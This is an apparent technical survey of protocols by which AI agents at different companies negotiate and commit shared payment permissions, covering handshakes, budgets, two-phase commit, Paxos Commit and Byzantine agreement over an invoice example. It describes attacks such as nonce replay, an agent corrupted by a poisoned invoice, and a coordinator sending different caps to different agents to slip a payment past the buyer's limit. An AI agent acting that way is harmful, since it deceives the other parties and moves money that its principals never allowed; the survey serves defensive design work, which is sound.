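InterSAGE only partly ties its documents together. Each credential names its agent and has to fit within that agent's card, but in the handshake each kernel signs only its own nonce. An impostor that has completed a handshake with the payment agent can later send the nonce and signature it received to the purchasing agent, which has never seen that nonce and finds the signature valid. Zou and colleagues' safeguards against replay, which are that nonces are single-use and expire after 60 seconds, don't prevent this, because the signature doesn't cover a time and the purchasing agent can't know which nonces the payment agent has used with others.

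The two kernels also derive their shared secret from the nonces and signatures alone, so an eavesdropper on an unencrypted connection sees everything needed to compute it. An encrypted connection that authenticates both ends would close both gaps, but the handshake would then depend on that connection for its security. The usual fix is for each side to sign the other's nonce together with both identities and the hashes above. Formal verification is good at finding such mistakes.

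### A receipt that names every document

*Agent Trust Negotiation* (Somoza, 2026) connects the layers more thoroughly. It is an individual draft on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one. The draft is dated 29 May 2026 and expires on 30 November. Somoza also supplied a prototype that demonstrates the handshake and the permission calculation.

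Each agent publishes three signed documents. A capability manifest lists what it is willing to do, and a delegation chain shows who authorised it. A provenance attestation describes the software and model it runs, which is useful evidence but can't prove that the agent will behave. The handshake itself is a state machine, meaning that the protocol fixes which message may follow which:

1. *Hello.* The initiator sends hashes of its three documents, the capabilities it wants, a nonce and the time.
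2. *Offer.* The responder checks the documents, computes the intersection and sends it back with hashes of its own three documents. The offer also repeats the initiator's nonce.
3. *Accept.* The initiator confirms the offered permissions. It may instead send a counter-proposal, at most twice.
4. *Receipt.* The responder sends a signed record of the agreed permissions, the hashes of all six documents and an expiry time.

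The sender signs every message. The swapped list from March would fail at the second step because its hash would not match the one in the signed offer, which belongs to the June list. The draft also limits the handshake to four round trips and 30 seconds.

The protocol also uses hashes to check that both agents define a capability the same way. Every capability refers to a document that defines it and includes that document's hash. If the bank and the buyer define "up to €3,000" differently, the hashes differ and the protocol drops the permission altogether. An agent can also list actions it refuses to take, and a refusal removes a permission even if the other documents allow it.

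An attacker might also delete the newer protocol versions from the initiator's hello so that both sides fall back on an older, weaker one. The responder therefore includes the list of versions it received in its signed offer, so the initiator can see whether any are missing.

In the last step, both agents must sign the receipt if they belong to different organisations, but none of the four messages returns the initiator's signature to the responder. The responder does hold the signed acceptance, which covers the same permissions. If the network loses the receipt, the payment agent treats the session as open while the purchasing agent is still waiting.

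On an IETF mailing list, Schwartz (2026) objected that the first version fetched documents over the web and then verified them through a separate chain of signatures. He found this much more complicated than ordinary web authentication and couldn't see a clear benefit. Somoza kept the signatures in the revised draft because an auditor may need to check a document long after the connection has closed. That is a good reason to use them when an invoice might be disputed months later, but ordinary web authentication would probably be enough for a single harmless query.

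Somoza describes the protocol as a source of evidence, not a means of prevention. An agent can sign a refusal to make payments and then make one anyway, and the receipt only helps prove the breach. For financial transactions, the draft therefore also requires run-time enforcement, such as a gate.

### Budgets and a security proof

Permissions alone don't limit how often an agent uses them. If the purchasing agent may query the billing agent during a session, it could send ten thousand queries. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) adds limits on the number of sessions, the messages in each session and the time an agent may stay active. A registry called the Provider first checks that each agent is on the other's contact list.

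A hash chain enforces the message budget. For a budget of three messages, the agent starts from a secret value s₀ and uses a hash function H to compute s₁ = H(s₀), s₂ = H(s₁) and s₃ = H(s₂). Its owner signs s₃ and the number 3. With its first message the agent reveals s₂, and the receiver checks that H(s₂) = s₃. The second message reveals s₁ and the third reveals s₀. For a fourth message the agent would need a value that hashes to s₀, which is practically impossible to find. In the full protocol, each hash also includes the session's number and the receiver's identity, so the agent can't reuse these values in another session.

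The smaller of the two agents' message budgets applies, so if the buyer allows 20 messages and the supplier 50, the session ends after 20. This holds even if one agent is corrupt, because the honest one checks the tickets. There are no such tickets for time, so if one agent is corrupt, only the honest agent's time limit is certain to apply. If both are corrupt, they can ignore the budgets together.

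Avizheh and colleagues prove the protocol secure in the universal composability framework. The proof shows that no attacker can distinguish the protocol from an ideal version in which an incorruptible referee delivers every message and enforces every budget. This holds even if the attacker has a quantum computer and other protocols are running at the same time. The proof assumes that the owners and the certificate authority are honest, that the Provider follows the protocol, that clocks are accurate and that hash functions behave like random functions.

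For language-model agents, a more important assumption is that the attacker chooses which agents to corrupt before the protocol starts. A purchasing agent that reads a poisoned invoice halfway through a session is corrupted after the start, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The tickets would still cap how many messages it can send, because its owner signed only a limited number of tickets. They wouldn't restrict what the messages ask for, because a request to pay €4,000 uses one ticket, the same as a question about a date.

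### Choosing a partner and signing a commitment

*Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (Huang, Sheriff and colleagues, 2025) includes the search for a partner, whereas the designs so far assume that an agent already knows whom it wants to work with. The requesting agent looks up candidates in a directory, ranks them and opens encrypted sessions with the best few. It accepts one and rejects the others, and the chosen provider signs a binding commitment. The provider then does the work, the requester decides whether to commit or abort, and both update their records and reputations.

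In a worked example, an agent needs a confidential contract translated from English into French within 24 hours. It finds four translation agents, drops one whose security is too weak, and picks a government-certified service over a faster one and a more expensive one. The commitment covers accuracy, confidentiality and the deadline, and sets penalties for breaches.

ACNBP extends a permissions handshake by having the parties check, before they sign, that their formats are compatible, that they attach the same meaning to the terms, and that the provider has the resources and authority to deliver. After signing, they also have a document that names both parties, the capabilities and the terms. Huang and colleagues provide an open-source implementation and a threat analysis, but no security proof.

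The requester alone decides whether to commit or abort, and does so after the work is done. This suits a translation, which a customer can reject, but works poorly for payments, because by then the bank has moved the money and an abort can only start a claim for compensation. For the invoice task, the useful agreement is the commitment signed before the work begins.

### What a handshake costs

Varshney (2026), in *The Cost of Saying Hello*, measured the handshakes that agents and tools already perform. These only establish what the other side can do and don't negotiate permissions. He tested MCP, A2A and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which merged into A2A in 2025 but is still in use. He ran each protocol's official software on one machine, with an artificial network delay of 50 milliseconds per round trip, and repeated each test 50 times.

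| Design | Round trips, first contact | Bytes sent / received | Median delay | Round trips, reconnection | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, before July 2026 | 3 | 1,147 / 1,522 | 230 ms | 3 | 230 ms |
| MCP, since July 2026 | 2 | 1,070 / 1,205 | 122 ms | 1 | 63.5 ms |
| A2A | 1 | 170 / 569 | 61.0 ms | 0 | 2.0 ms |
| ACP | 1 | 149 / 633 | 62.1 ms | 0 | 6.6 ms |

The new MCP doesn't require an opening handshake, but a client that needs a server's tool list before the first call still has to request it. If the client also stores the server's protocol version, it can reconnect in 6.6 ms without a round trip.

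The number of round trips explains nearly all of the delay, and message size hardly matters. When Varshney made the other side wait two seconds before every response, the old version of MCP took six seconds to get ready, the new version took four, and A2A and ACP took two. If a language model or a person had to think before each reply in a permission handshake, every round trip would add a similar delay.

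If a language model reads the list of capabilities, the list also takes up space in the model's context window. Each entry takes about 24 tokens (the word fragments that models process) in A2A, 78 in MCP and 107 in ACP. A partner's list of 200 capabilities would take 21,405 tokens in ACP, or 11% of a 200,000-token window. Ordinary code can compare permissions without showing the list to the model.

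A2A and ACP reconnect with zero round trips by reusing a saved description of the other agent, but the client has no low-overhead way to tell whether that description is out of date. This is the same problem as the March list, but without an attacker. Varshney also had an agent publish a card with the invented protocol version 99.0.0, and the A2A client proceeded without a warning because A2A checks versions with each request, not in the handshake.

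None of these tests included authentication, so a secure handshake will need more time and data. Avizheh and colleagues measured about 20 ms of cryptography per session and 88.65 kilobytes of traffic to set up the session, compared with 2.12 kilobytes for an earlier system without protection against quantum computers. With agents in Europe and Asia and the Provider in the United States, the protocol added 0.176 seconds to tasks that took roughly 8 to 32 seconds, or about 2% at most. Somoza estimates 500 to 1,500 ms for a first contact and 150 to 300 ms when the documents are already saved. Delays of this size are negligible for a batch of invoices.

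### The limit of pairwise agreement

Each of these handshakes establishes agreement between two agents, but the invoice task involves three. Suppose the billing agent completes a handshake with the purchasing agent, and the purchasing agent then completes one with the payment agent.

| Handshake | Payment limit |
|---|---|
| Billing agent and purchasing agent | min(8,000, 5,000) = €5,000 |
| Purchasing agent and payment agent | min(5,000, 3,000) = €3,000 |
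| Billing agent and payment agent | no agreement |

The bank's gate now refuses a €4,000 invoice too late, just as it did under fixed permissions. The billing agent's signed record allows the payment, so the supplier ships before the gate blocks the payment. Both handshakes worked correctly and nobody lied, but nothing required the supplier and the bank to use the same configuration.

A third handshake, between the billing agent and the payment agent, gets closer. Each agent can then intersect the results of its own two sessions. If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the three proposals, the first agent computes

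(P₁ ∩ P₂) ∩ (P₁ ∩ P₃) = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ P₃

and the other two arrive at the same set, with a limit of €3,000. The number of handshakes grows quickly, since n agents need n(n − 1)/2 of them, or 45 for ten agents. The calculation also works only if every agent makes the same proposal in all its sessions. If the bank lowers its limit to €2,000 after its handshake with the buyer but before the one with the supplier, the purchasing agent ends up with €3,000 and the billing agent with €2,000.

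Policies for particular partners cause the same problem even when nothing changes. Suppose the bank caps this buyer at €1,000 because the buyer is a new customer. The purchasing agent learns of the cap in its session with the bank, but the billing agent doesn't learn of it in either of its sessions, so it still computes €3,000.

MAGIQ supports sessions in which one agent coordinates several others. The coordinating agent's owner signs a single hash that covers the message tickets for all of the agent's sessions, so the agent can't exceed its total budget by spreading messages over many partners. The coordinating agent still has a separate session with each partner, and the partners make no agreements with one another.

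The purchasing agent could also propose the €5,000 limit from the first handshake to the bank on behalf of both companies. The second handshake would then produce a limit of €3,000, which is right for all three. But the billing agent would still have €5,000 on record until someone sent it the new figure, and the other two couldn't safely start until it had confirmed the change.

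## Two-phase commit among several agents

Two-phase commit extends that confirmation to the whole group. Databases have used it since the 1970s to ensure that a change involving several machines is made on all of them or none. One process, the coordinator, collects a vote from every participant and then announces a single decision, commit or abort. No published protocol seems to do this for a set of permissions proposed by several agents, so the version below applies the classical protocol to the invoice task.

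### From proposals to a decision

The coordinator can run on its own server or alongside one of the agents. Suppose for now that it has its own server and follows the protocol honestly.

1. *Propose.* Each agent sends the coordinator its proposal.
2. *Prepare.* The coordinator computes the meet and sends the resulting configuration to every agent with a digest. The digest is a hash of the permissions, the task's number, the list of participants and an expiry time.
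3. *Vote.* Each agent recomputes the digest, compares the configuration with its principal's current limits, and votes yes or no on that digest. It writes a yes vote to disk before sending it.
4. *Decide.* If every agent votes yes, the coordinator writes "commit" to disk and announces it. If one agent votes no, or a vote doesn't arrive in time, the coordinator announces "abort".
5. *Install.* After a commit, each agent's gate loads the configuration and sends an acknowledgement. After an abort, the agents discard the configuration.

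In the invoice task, the coordinator sends out the meet of the three proposals, which has a payment limit of €3,000, and all three agents can vote yes. The billing agent learns the bank's limit before the supplier ships anything. Two separate handshakes could not ensure this. If the bank caps this buyer at €1,000, the cap is in the bank's proposal and therefore in the configuration all three agents share.

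The vote lets each agent catch problems that arose after it sent its proposal. The bank may have lowered its limit to €2,000 in the meantime, or the coordinator may have made a mistake. In either case the payment agent finds that €3,000 is too high and votes no, and the companies need a new round. Ordinary code can check whether €3,000 is within the limit, so this step doesn't need a language model. An agent that votes yes also gives up its freedom to withdraw.

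An agent needs only its own principal's limits to check the configuration, so the companies don't have to show each other their proposals. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a study of records shared between companies' agents, describes the same pattern, in which parties that may not see one another's terms each end up with a private channel to a hub, and only the hub holds everything. The privacy is imperfect, because a buyer that proposed a limit of €5,000 and receives one of €3,000 can tell that somebody has a lower limit. The agents also can't check whether the coordinator made the configuration stricter than necessary.

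The list of participants has to be final before the vote. In the classical protocol, as *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes it, participants join first and then the list closes. The coordinator can commit only once the list is closed and everyone on it is ready. If the list stayed open, a freight company's agent could join the invoice task after the vote and work under a configuration that nobody had checked against that agent's limits.

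### Why two participants can't decide differently

In Gray and Lamport's description, a participant starts in a working state, enters a prepared state when it votes yes, and ends as either committed or aborted. They require that a final state never changes and that no participant commits if another aborts. Two-phase commit satisfies the second requirement.

Under two-phase commit, the purchasing agent cannot commit while the payment agent aborts. The purchasing agent commits only after the coordinator announces a commit, which requires a yes vote from every agent. Once the payment agent has voted yes, it can abort only if the coordinator tells it to. The coordinator makes one decision and writes it to disk before announcing it, so it can't tell one agent to commit and the other to abort, even if it restarts.

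The digest extends this from the decision to the permissions. Both agents voted on the same digest, and finding two different texts with the same digest is practically impossible, so they hold the same configuration C. Each agent i also checked that C ⊆ Lᵢ before voting yes, so C was within each agent's limit when that agent voted. These are the first two of the four properties that a protocol for prior agreement may guarantee.

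The argument doesn't depend on timing. It holds when messages are lost, late or repeated, and when agents crash, provided they can recover their votes after restarting. An agent must therefore write its vote to disk, because a language model's context may be gone after a restart. The argument fails if the coordinator lies. If an agent misstates its principal's limits, the second property holds only for the limits it reported.

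Gray and Lamport wrote a formal specification of the classical protocol and checked it with TLC, a model checker that explores every state a system with a fixed number of participants can reach. They judged the configurations they checked large enough to make an error unlikely.

*Scenario Proofs for Verification of Distributed Protocols* (Ang, Pîrlea and Mathur, 2026) contains a proof of two-phase commit for any number of participants. Such proofs usually need an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step, and a strong enough invariant can be hard to find. Ang and colleagues instead describe a typical run and show that every other run is equivalent to it. In their typical run, the coordinator asks for votes, the participants vote one after another, the coordinator counts each vote immediately, and then it decides.

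With three participants, the three votes and three counts can happen in 90 orders. Steps that concern different participants can be swapped without changing the outcome, so all 90 orders can be rearranged into the typical run. Counting a no vote can't be swapped with the decision, because the decision depends on that count. Ang and colleagues prove that, in the typical run, the coordinator commits only after every participant has voted yes and aborts only if at least one has refused.

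They worked out the proof by hand, and it covers less than the invoice task needs. Their model ends with the coordinator's decision, so participants never receive or install anything. The coordinator never crashes in the model, and it aborts only after counting a no vote, never because a vote is late. Gray and Lamport's specification includes the participants' final states and spontaneous aborts, but a model checker can confirm it only for the numbers of participants tried. Neither model includes permissions or digests, so the step from "same decision" to "same configuration" depends on the argument above, which nobody has checked by machine.

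### Counting the messages

For n agents and a separate coordinator, the vote and the decision take 4n messages:

| Message | Number | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration and digest, to each agent | n | 3 |
| Vote, from each agent | n | 3 |
| Decision, to each agent | n | 3 |
| Acknowledgement, from each agent | n | 3 |
| Total | 4n | 12 |

The proposals add another n messages, which makes 15 for the invoice task. Gray and Lamport count 3n − 1 messages, or 8 for three participants. They leave out the acknowledgements, and in their version one participant starts the process by sending its yes vote without waiting for a request. They also count n + 1 writes to disk, one for each participant's vote and one for the decision.

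The number of messages grows in proportion to the number of agents. Ten agents need 40 messages, or 50 including their proposals. Pairwise handshakes would need 180, because ten agents form 45 pairs and each handshake takes four messages.

### The activation gap

All participants reach the same decision, but they don't learn of it at the same moment. Gray and Lamport's specification allows them to enter the committed state in any order. Suppose the purchasing agent receives the commit message at 10:00 and immediately emails the supplier that a payment of €2,800 is on its way. The network drops the commit message to the payment agent, and the coordinator resends it at 10:05. Until then, the bank's gate has no configuration for this task, so it rejects the payment.

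The gap is more dangerous when the new configuration replaces an old one. If the bank's gate still holds the old limit of €4,000, it lets through a payment of €3,500 that the new configuration forbids. In both cases every agent followed the protocol, but one of them acted before the configuration was in force everywhere. So two-phase commit alone doesn't provide the third property, no early start.

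One remedy is a start signal, which the coordinator sends to the agents only after every gate has acknowledged that it loaded the configuration. This adds n messages and brings the total for the invoice task to 18, including the proposals. The messages travel in six steps, or three round trips, which would take about 150 ms at the 50 ms per round trip that Varshney used in his tests.

Start signals also arrive at different times. This is harmless if each gate handles requests as soon as it has loaded the configuration, and only the agents wait for the signal before taking their first steps. If the bank's gate also refused requests until its own start signal arrived, the purchasing agent could again start too early.

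Each gate can also check the acknowledgements itself. Each gate signs a statement that it has loaded the configuration with this digest, and no gate lets its agent act until it holds valid statements from all n gates. The gates can send these statements directly to one another, which takes n(n − 1) messages, or 6 for three agents and 90 for ten. The agents can then start even if the coordinator crashes right after its decision has reached everyone, and nobody has to trust the coordinator's count. With either remedy, the acknowledgement should come from the gate, because an agent could falsely claim that its gate has loaded the configuration.

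A simpler check solves part of the problem. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) describes a gate for commands that AI agents send to wireless networks. An approval is valid only if the policy version at execution matches the version the system issued it for. In one emulated network, the comparison and the action formed a single indivisible step, so the version couldn't change in between. If every payment request carried the digest of the new configuration, the bank's gate could likewise reject requests until it had loaded that configuration. But this wouldn't stop the early email, which never passes through the bank's gate.

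### When the coordinator crashes

If a participant crashes before voting, the problem is easy to handle because the coordinator stops waiting and aborts. A coordinator crash is harder to handle. Suppose all three agents have voted yes and then the coordinator's server fails. The coordinator may have decided to commit, aborted because one vote came late, or not decided at all.

The agents can ask one another. An agent that has received the decision can pass it on, and one that hasn't voted yet can vote no so that everyone can abort. If all have voted yes and none has heard anything, asking doesn't help, because a commit message may still be on its way. The agents then have to wait, which computer scientists call blocking, until the coordinator comes back and reads its decision from disk.

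Blocking is a problem in a database because the waiting participants keep records locked. An agent that is unsure whether a configuration is in force can stay within its limits by doing nothing, but its yes vote also commits it to the configuration's restrictions, which it must obey while it waits. Suppose the configuration forbids the buyer to pay the invoices in the batch by any other route. If the waiting buyer pays one of them by card and the decision is to commit, the bank pays the same invoice a second time.

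The waiting agent must therefore take only actions that are allowed under both possible outcomes. If C_old is the set of actions allowed without the new agreement and C_new is the set allowed under it, only the actions in C_old ∩ C_new are safe. In a new task, this excludes the bank payments, which need the new agreement, and the card payments, which the new agreement forbids. If the companies are replacing a limit of €4,000 with one of €3,000, the agent can keep making payments of up to €3,000.

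A start signal relaxes this only a little. An agent that hasn't acknowledged the configuration can be sure that no other agent has started. But it has promised to install the configuration whenever a commit arrives, so until then it can't do anything that would prevent it from keeping that promise. *From Conversations to Commitments* notes that a hotel's agent has to allocate a room before it confirms a booking. Similarly, if the bank sets aside €20,000 of the buyer's credit for the batch before voting yes, the buyer can't use that credit while the agents wait.

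Meanwhile the supplier doesn't get its money, even for invoices nobody objects to. An agent can't safely limit the wait by putting a deadline on its vote and aborting when the deadline passes, because the purchasing agent may already have received the commit while the payment agent's copy was lost.

An expiry time on the configuration itself is safe if the agents' clocks roughly agree. If the configuration expires at 18:00, it is not in force after that, whatever the coordinator decided, and the bank can release the credit. Permissions have this advantage over most database changes, which are permanent. The expiry time limits how long the agents can be stuck, but the day's work is still lost.

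### Several coordinators

*Fast Commitment for Geo-Distributed Transactions via Decentralized Co-coordinators* (2023) summarises several other protocols that try to remove the blocking. Three-phase commit adds a round in which every participant acknowledges the coming commit before any of them carries it out. Easy Commit requires participants to forward the decision to all the others before they commit. Gray and Lamport point out that earlier designs usually appointed a new coordinator after a crash, but they knew of none with a complete algorithm and a proof that it met a clearly stated condition. For example, a standard textbook didn't explain what to do if two processes both acted as coordinator, which can happen when the first was slow but hadn't crashed.

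Their own solution, Paxos Commit, spreads the coordinator's memory over 2F + 1 processes called acceptors and keeps working if F of them fail. With F = 1 there are three acceptors, so the buyer, the supplier and the bank could each run one. Each agent sends its vote to the acceptors, and a yes vote counts once a majority of them have recorded it. A leader process gathers the results and announces the decision.

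If the leader crashes, another takes over with a higher number and asks a majority of the acceptors what they have recorded. Any two majorities of the three acceptors share at least one member, so the new leader finds any vote that a majority has already recorded, and it must keep that vote. If it finds no vote from an agent, it may try to record an abort for that agent, but never a yes. Once an acceptor has answered the new leader, it ignores messages with lower numbers, so an old leader that reappears can't cause a conflicting decision.

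A majority of acceptors is enough to record the votes, but the task still needs a yes from every agent. The bank can therefore veto it even if the other two companies' acceptors form a majority.

The extra safety requires a few more messages. The figures below come from applying Gray and Lamport's formulas to three agents, with F = 1 and one acceptor at each company. They exclude proposals, acknowledgements and start signals. The two-phase commit figures are for a coordinator that runs alongside one of the agents.

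| Protocol | Messages | Successive message delays |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase commit | 6 | 4 |
| Paxos Commit | 9 | 5 |
| Paxos Commit, faster version | 10 | 4 |

For a batch of invoices, surviving a server crash is worth three or four more messages. Paxos Commit can still stall. Gray and Lamport cite Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's theorem that no deterministic protocol can both stay safe and guarantee progress if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one process may fail. Paxos Commit makes progress when a majority of acceptors and a single leader can communicate promptly for long enough. It tolerates acceptors that crash, but not acceptors that send false messages. The model checker TLC tested Paxos Commit only on configurations too small to reveal subtle errors, so Gray and Lamport rely on existing proofs of the underlying Paxos algorithm.

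### The nearest published designs

Several recent protocols for agents use the word "commit" for an action. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) lets agents that belong to different principals work on shared files or plans. The agents first announce what they intend to change, and a coordinator reports overlaps. Each session must then use one of two models:

- In the *pre-commit* model, an agent proposes an operation, the coordinator reviews and authorises it, the agent carries it out, and then it sends a commit message.
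- In the *post-commit* model, the agent carries out the operation first and reports it afterwards. If a conflict emerges, someone may have to compensate for it.

In both models the commit message means that a change is finished, whereas in two-phase commit it means that the decision has been made and participants can proceed. Qian and colleagues recommend the pre-commit model for work across organisations. This makes sense for invoices, since under the post-commit model a payment would go out before anyone reviewed it. If the coordinator is unavailable, MPAC requires participants to stop changing anything shared, so work can stall as it does in two-phase commit.

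Qian and colleagues measured a code review by three agents running on Claude Sonnet 4. In the baseline, the agents worked one after another and a human passed on information. With MPAC, they worked in parallel.

| | One after another | With MPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 131.76 s | 27.38 s |
| Decision time, summed over the agents | 63.11 s | 57.13 s |
| Waiting and rework, summed over the agents | 68.65 s | 3.02 s |

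The team ran each version once. Much of the gain must come from working in parallel, since three agents evenly splitting 57 seconds of decisions would finish in 19 seconds. A fairer baseline would be three parallel agents without MPAC. The benchmark also doesn't separately measure the pre-commit model, which the team demonstrated in a different scenario. The two implementations pass 223 tests, including 66 that simulate attempts to get around the rules, but nobody has formally verified the protocol, and it relies on an honest coordinator.

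The three companies could treat their configuration as a shared file and use MPAC to change it. The coordinator would then authorise each new version, so the protocol would need an extra rule that every principal's agent must first vote yes.

*When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes another design, which checks an agent's action against the current policy when the action takes effect, in case the policy has changed since the agent planned it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual book, sketches how a group of agents could avoid committing to incompatible acts. Its formal specification is an excerpt that lacks the definitions needed to run it.

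The closest match commits permissions, but they come from a single author. *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (Nazir, Rehmani and colleagues, 2026) presents SPEAR-Q, a system that protects data such as medical records with rules that stay attached to the data. Several servers, which the paper calls Policy Authority Nodes, judge each request to see the data. A change of policy goes through these steps:

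1. The data's owner, or another authorised issuer, signs a new policy with a version number and a digest.
2. The system checks the digest, the issuer and the signature, and rejects any version that isn't newer than the current one.
3. The nodes commit the update through Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a log in the same order on several machines. This requires a majority.
4. Each node installs the policy and reports the version and digest it now holds.
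5. The policy becomes active once a majority of nodes report the same version and digest. Until then, the old one applies.

SPEAR-Q therefore separates the commit from the activation, as the start signal does. Nazir and colleagues tested it on separate machines in a cyber-security test range. In a cluster of seven nodes, the policy stayed inactive until the fourth node installed it, after 7.17 ms on average, and the last node followed at 13.48 ms. In tests with three, five and seven nodes, the system rejected repeated and outdated versions and never activated a policy that too few nodes had installed.

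In SPEAR-Q, acknowledgements from a majority are enough because every release of data needs approval from a majority of all nodes, and a node with an outdated policy can't take part. The invoice task has no such safeguard. If the buyer and the supplier had installed the configuration but the bank hadn't, the configuration would count as active even though only the bank's gate can stop a payment. All three companies would therefore have to acknowledge the configuration. They would also have to add the proposals and the veto, because SPEAR-Q's nodes check who signed a policy but can't propose or reject its content.

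*JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) lets several organisations write the policy. To justify an action, an agent must attach a set of policy statements. The action is permitted if the statements together form a valid policy, their stated authors really made them, and at least one of them is a current agreement among the agents. For example, an agent might justify a payment of €2,800 with an agreement that limits payments to €3,000 and requires the buyer's approval, together with the buyer's statement that it approves this invoice.

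Only the agreements need to be the same for everyone, and the other statements can go to whoever needs them. Esterhuyse and colleagues used the proof checker Rocq to prove that later statements or changes to the agreements can't refute an earlier finding that an action was permitted. They leave open how agents reach an agreement, so that designers can choose a suitable protocol. Two-phase commit could be that protocol if a configuration counted as agreed only after every gate had acknowledged it.

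## Agents that tell different agents different things

Two-phase commit gives every agent the same decision only if the coordinator is honest. Suppose the coordinator runs alongside the supplier's billing agent, and the supplier wants large invoices paid without human review. The buyer's limit is now €3,000 and the bank's is €5,000, so the correct cap is €3,000. The coordinator sends the purchasing agent a configuration with a €3,000 cap and the payment agent one with a €5,000 cap. Each agent finds its version within its own principal's limit and votes yes. The coordinator then tells both to commit, and the bank's gate lets through a €4,500 payment that the buyer never allowed.

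The digest doesn't prevent this, because each agent recomputes the digest from the text it received. Both digests are correct, but the agents never compare them. Their only protection is the check against their own limits, which the coordinator can always get past by sending each agent its own proposal back.

An agent can equivocate by mistake. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts an agent as Byzantine even if it follows the protocol and only makes mistakes, because the other agents can't tell the difference. A language model that coordinates the others by writing each a separate message could get the cap wrong in one message.

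### Why three agents cannot tolerate one liar

The obvious remedy is for the agents to tell each other what the coordinator sent. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), showed that this fails for three participants if their messages are unsigned. In their story, a general sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the general, may be a traitor. A solution must meet two conditions:

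- All honest receivers adopt the same value.
- If the sender is honest, they adopt the value it sent.

The Byzantine generals problem is closely related to two-phase commit. *Byzantine Generals and Transaction Commit Protocols* shows that designing a fault-tolerant commit protocol is equivalent to solving a weaker form of the problem.

In this example, every message arrives, each receiver knows who sent it, and the agents can tell when no message was sent. The coordinator sends a cap to the purchasing agent and the payment agent, which then tell each other what they received.

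| Case | Liar | What the purchasing agent hears | What the payment agent hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment agent | coordinator: €3,000; payment agent: "I got €5,000" | (lying) |
| 2 | Coordinator | coordinator: €3,000; payment agent: "I got €5,000" | coordinator: €5,000; purchasing agent: "I got €3,000" |
| 3 | Purchasing agent | (lying) | coordinator: €5,000; purchasing agent: "I got €3,000" |

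In case 1 the coordinator is honest, so the purchasing agent must adopt €3,000. It receives the same messages in case 2, so it must adopt €3,000 there too. In case 3 the coordinator is honest and sent €5,000, so the payment agent must adopt €5,000. The payment agent receives the same messages in case 2, so it adopts €5,000 there too. The two honest agents therefore adopt different caps in case 2. More rounds of messages don't help if the liar keeps its lies consistent.

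Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about such protocols are often wrong, and they refer to a rigorous proof in their earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport). Before that paper, researchers generally assumed that three computers could tolerate a fault in one of them.

Without signatures, a group needs at least 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f liars. The proof reduces larger groups to the case of three. If six agents could tolerate two liars, three companies could run two agents each and tolerate one dishonest company, since it would control only two agents. But three participants can't tolerate one liar. The same argument works for any group of 3f or fewer agents, because three companies can split it so that each runs at most f. The bound still holds if the agents' caps only have to be roughly equal.

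Four participants can reach agreement even if one of them lies. Suppose an auditor's agent joins as a third receiver. Each receiver passes on the coordinator's figure to the other two and adopts the median of the three figures it then holds. If the coordinator lies by sending €3,000 to one receiver, €4,000 to another and €5,000 to the third, all three end up with the same set of figures and adopt €4,000. If the coordinator is honest and the payment agent lies, each honest receiver still holds two copies of the true figure, so the median is correct.

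An agreed cap of €4,000 is still above the buyer's limit. The companies would do better to use the algorithm to send their proposals. If every agent does this, all honest agents hold the same set of proposals and compute the same meet without a coordinator. With four agents, each proposal takes nine messages, for a total of 36. Tolerating two liars takes seven agents and 156 messages per proposal.

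The bound applies to groups that must reach a result even if a member lies. The three companies can instead give up when their agents' digests differ. Each agent can tell the other two directly which digest it received, and install the configuration only if all three match. Any two honest agents that install a configuration then install the same one, because each has compared its digest with the other's. However, a single liar can stop the task, and it can stop one honest agent but not the other. If the billing agent gives the purchasing agent the right digest and the payment agent a wrong one, only the purchasing agent installs the configuration, and it emails the supplier about a payment that the bank's gate will reject.

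### What signatures change

If nobody can forge a signature, three participants can tolerate one liar. The coordinator signs each configuration it sends, and the agents forward the signed texts to each other. In case 1, the payment agent can no longer claim that it received €5,000, because it can't produce a text with that amount signed by the coordinator. In case 2, both agents end up with two texts signed by the coordinator for the same task and round, one for €3,000 and one for €5,000. They know the coordinator lied, and any fixed rule they apply to the two texts gives them the same result, though for permissions the sensible rule is to abort.

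Lamport and colleagues proved that signed messages let honest agents agree despite any number of liars, but f liars require f + 1 rounds of messages. With two liars, the coordinator could give the €5,000 text to an accomplice, who shows it to only one honest agent at the last moment. The algorithm therefore accepts a text in the last round only if f agents besides the coordinator have signed it. Since the coordinator is one of the f liars, at least one of those signers is honest and has already sent the text to everyone.

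Signatures also deal with the uneven stop. One remedy for the activation gap was for each gate to wait until it has signed statements from all gates that they have loaded the same digest. If the billing agent's side sends its statement only to the buyer's gate, that gate can forward it to the bank's gate, which can check the signature instead of having to trust the buyer's gate.

The smaller number of participants is enough only if the agents can rely on deadlines. If a message can be late by an unknown amount, an agent that has seen one version can't tell whether a second one is still on its way. Under those conditions, a group again needs 3f + 1 participants to stay safe and eventually finish, even with signatures.

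### How a quorum certificate rules out two versions

Without reliable deadlines, a group can't wait for everyone, because up to f of its n participants may never answer. It can wait for n − f signatures, which is 2f + 1 if n = 3f + 1. A quorum certificate is a set of 2f + 1 signatures from different participants on the same digest. Honest participants sign only one digest per round.

Suppose two certificates exist, with sets of signers A and B. Together they can't contain more than 3f + 1 participants, so

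|A ∩ B| ≥ (2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

At most f participants lie, so at least one honest participant signed both certificates. That participant signed only one digest, so both certificates cover the same one.

With four participants and one liar, a certificate needs three signatures. Suppose the supplier's agent signs both versions, the buyer's agent signs the €3,000 text and the bank's agent signs the €5,000 text. Each version then has two signatures. The auditor's agent signs only one version, so at most one gets a certificate. An agent that holds the other text notices the conflict when the certificate arrives, because the certificate's digest doesn't match that of its own text. Anyone who sees both of the supplier's agent's signatures also has proof that it lied.

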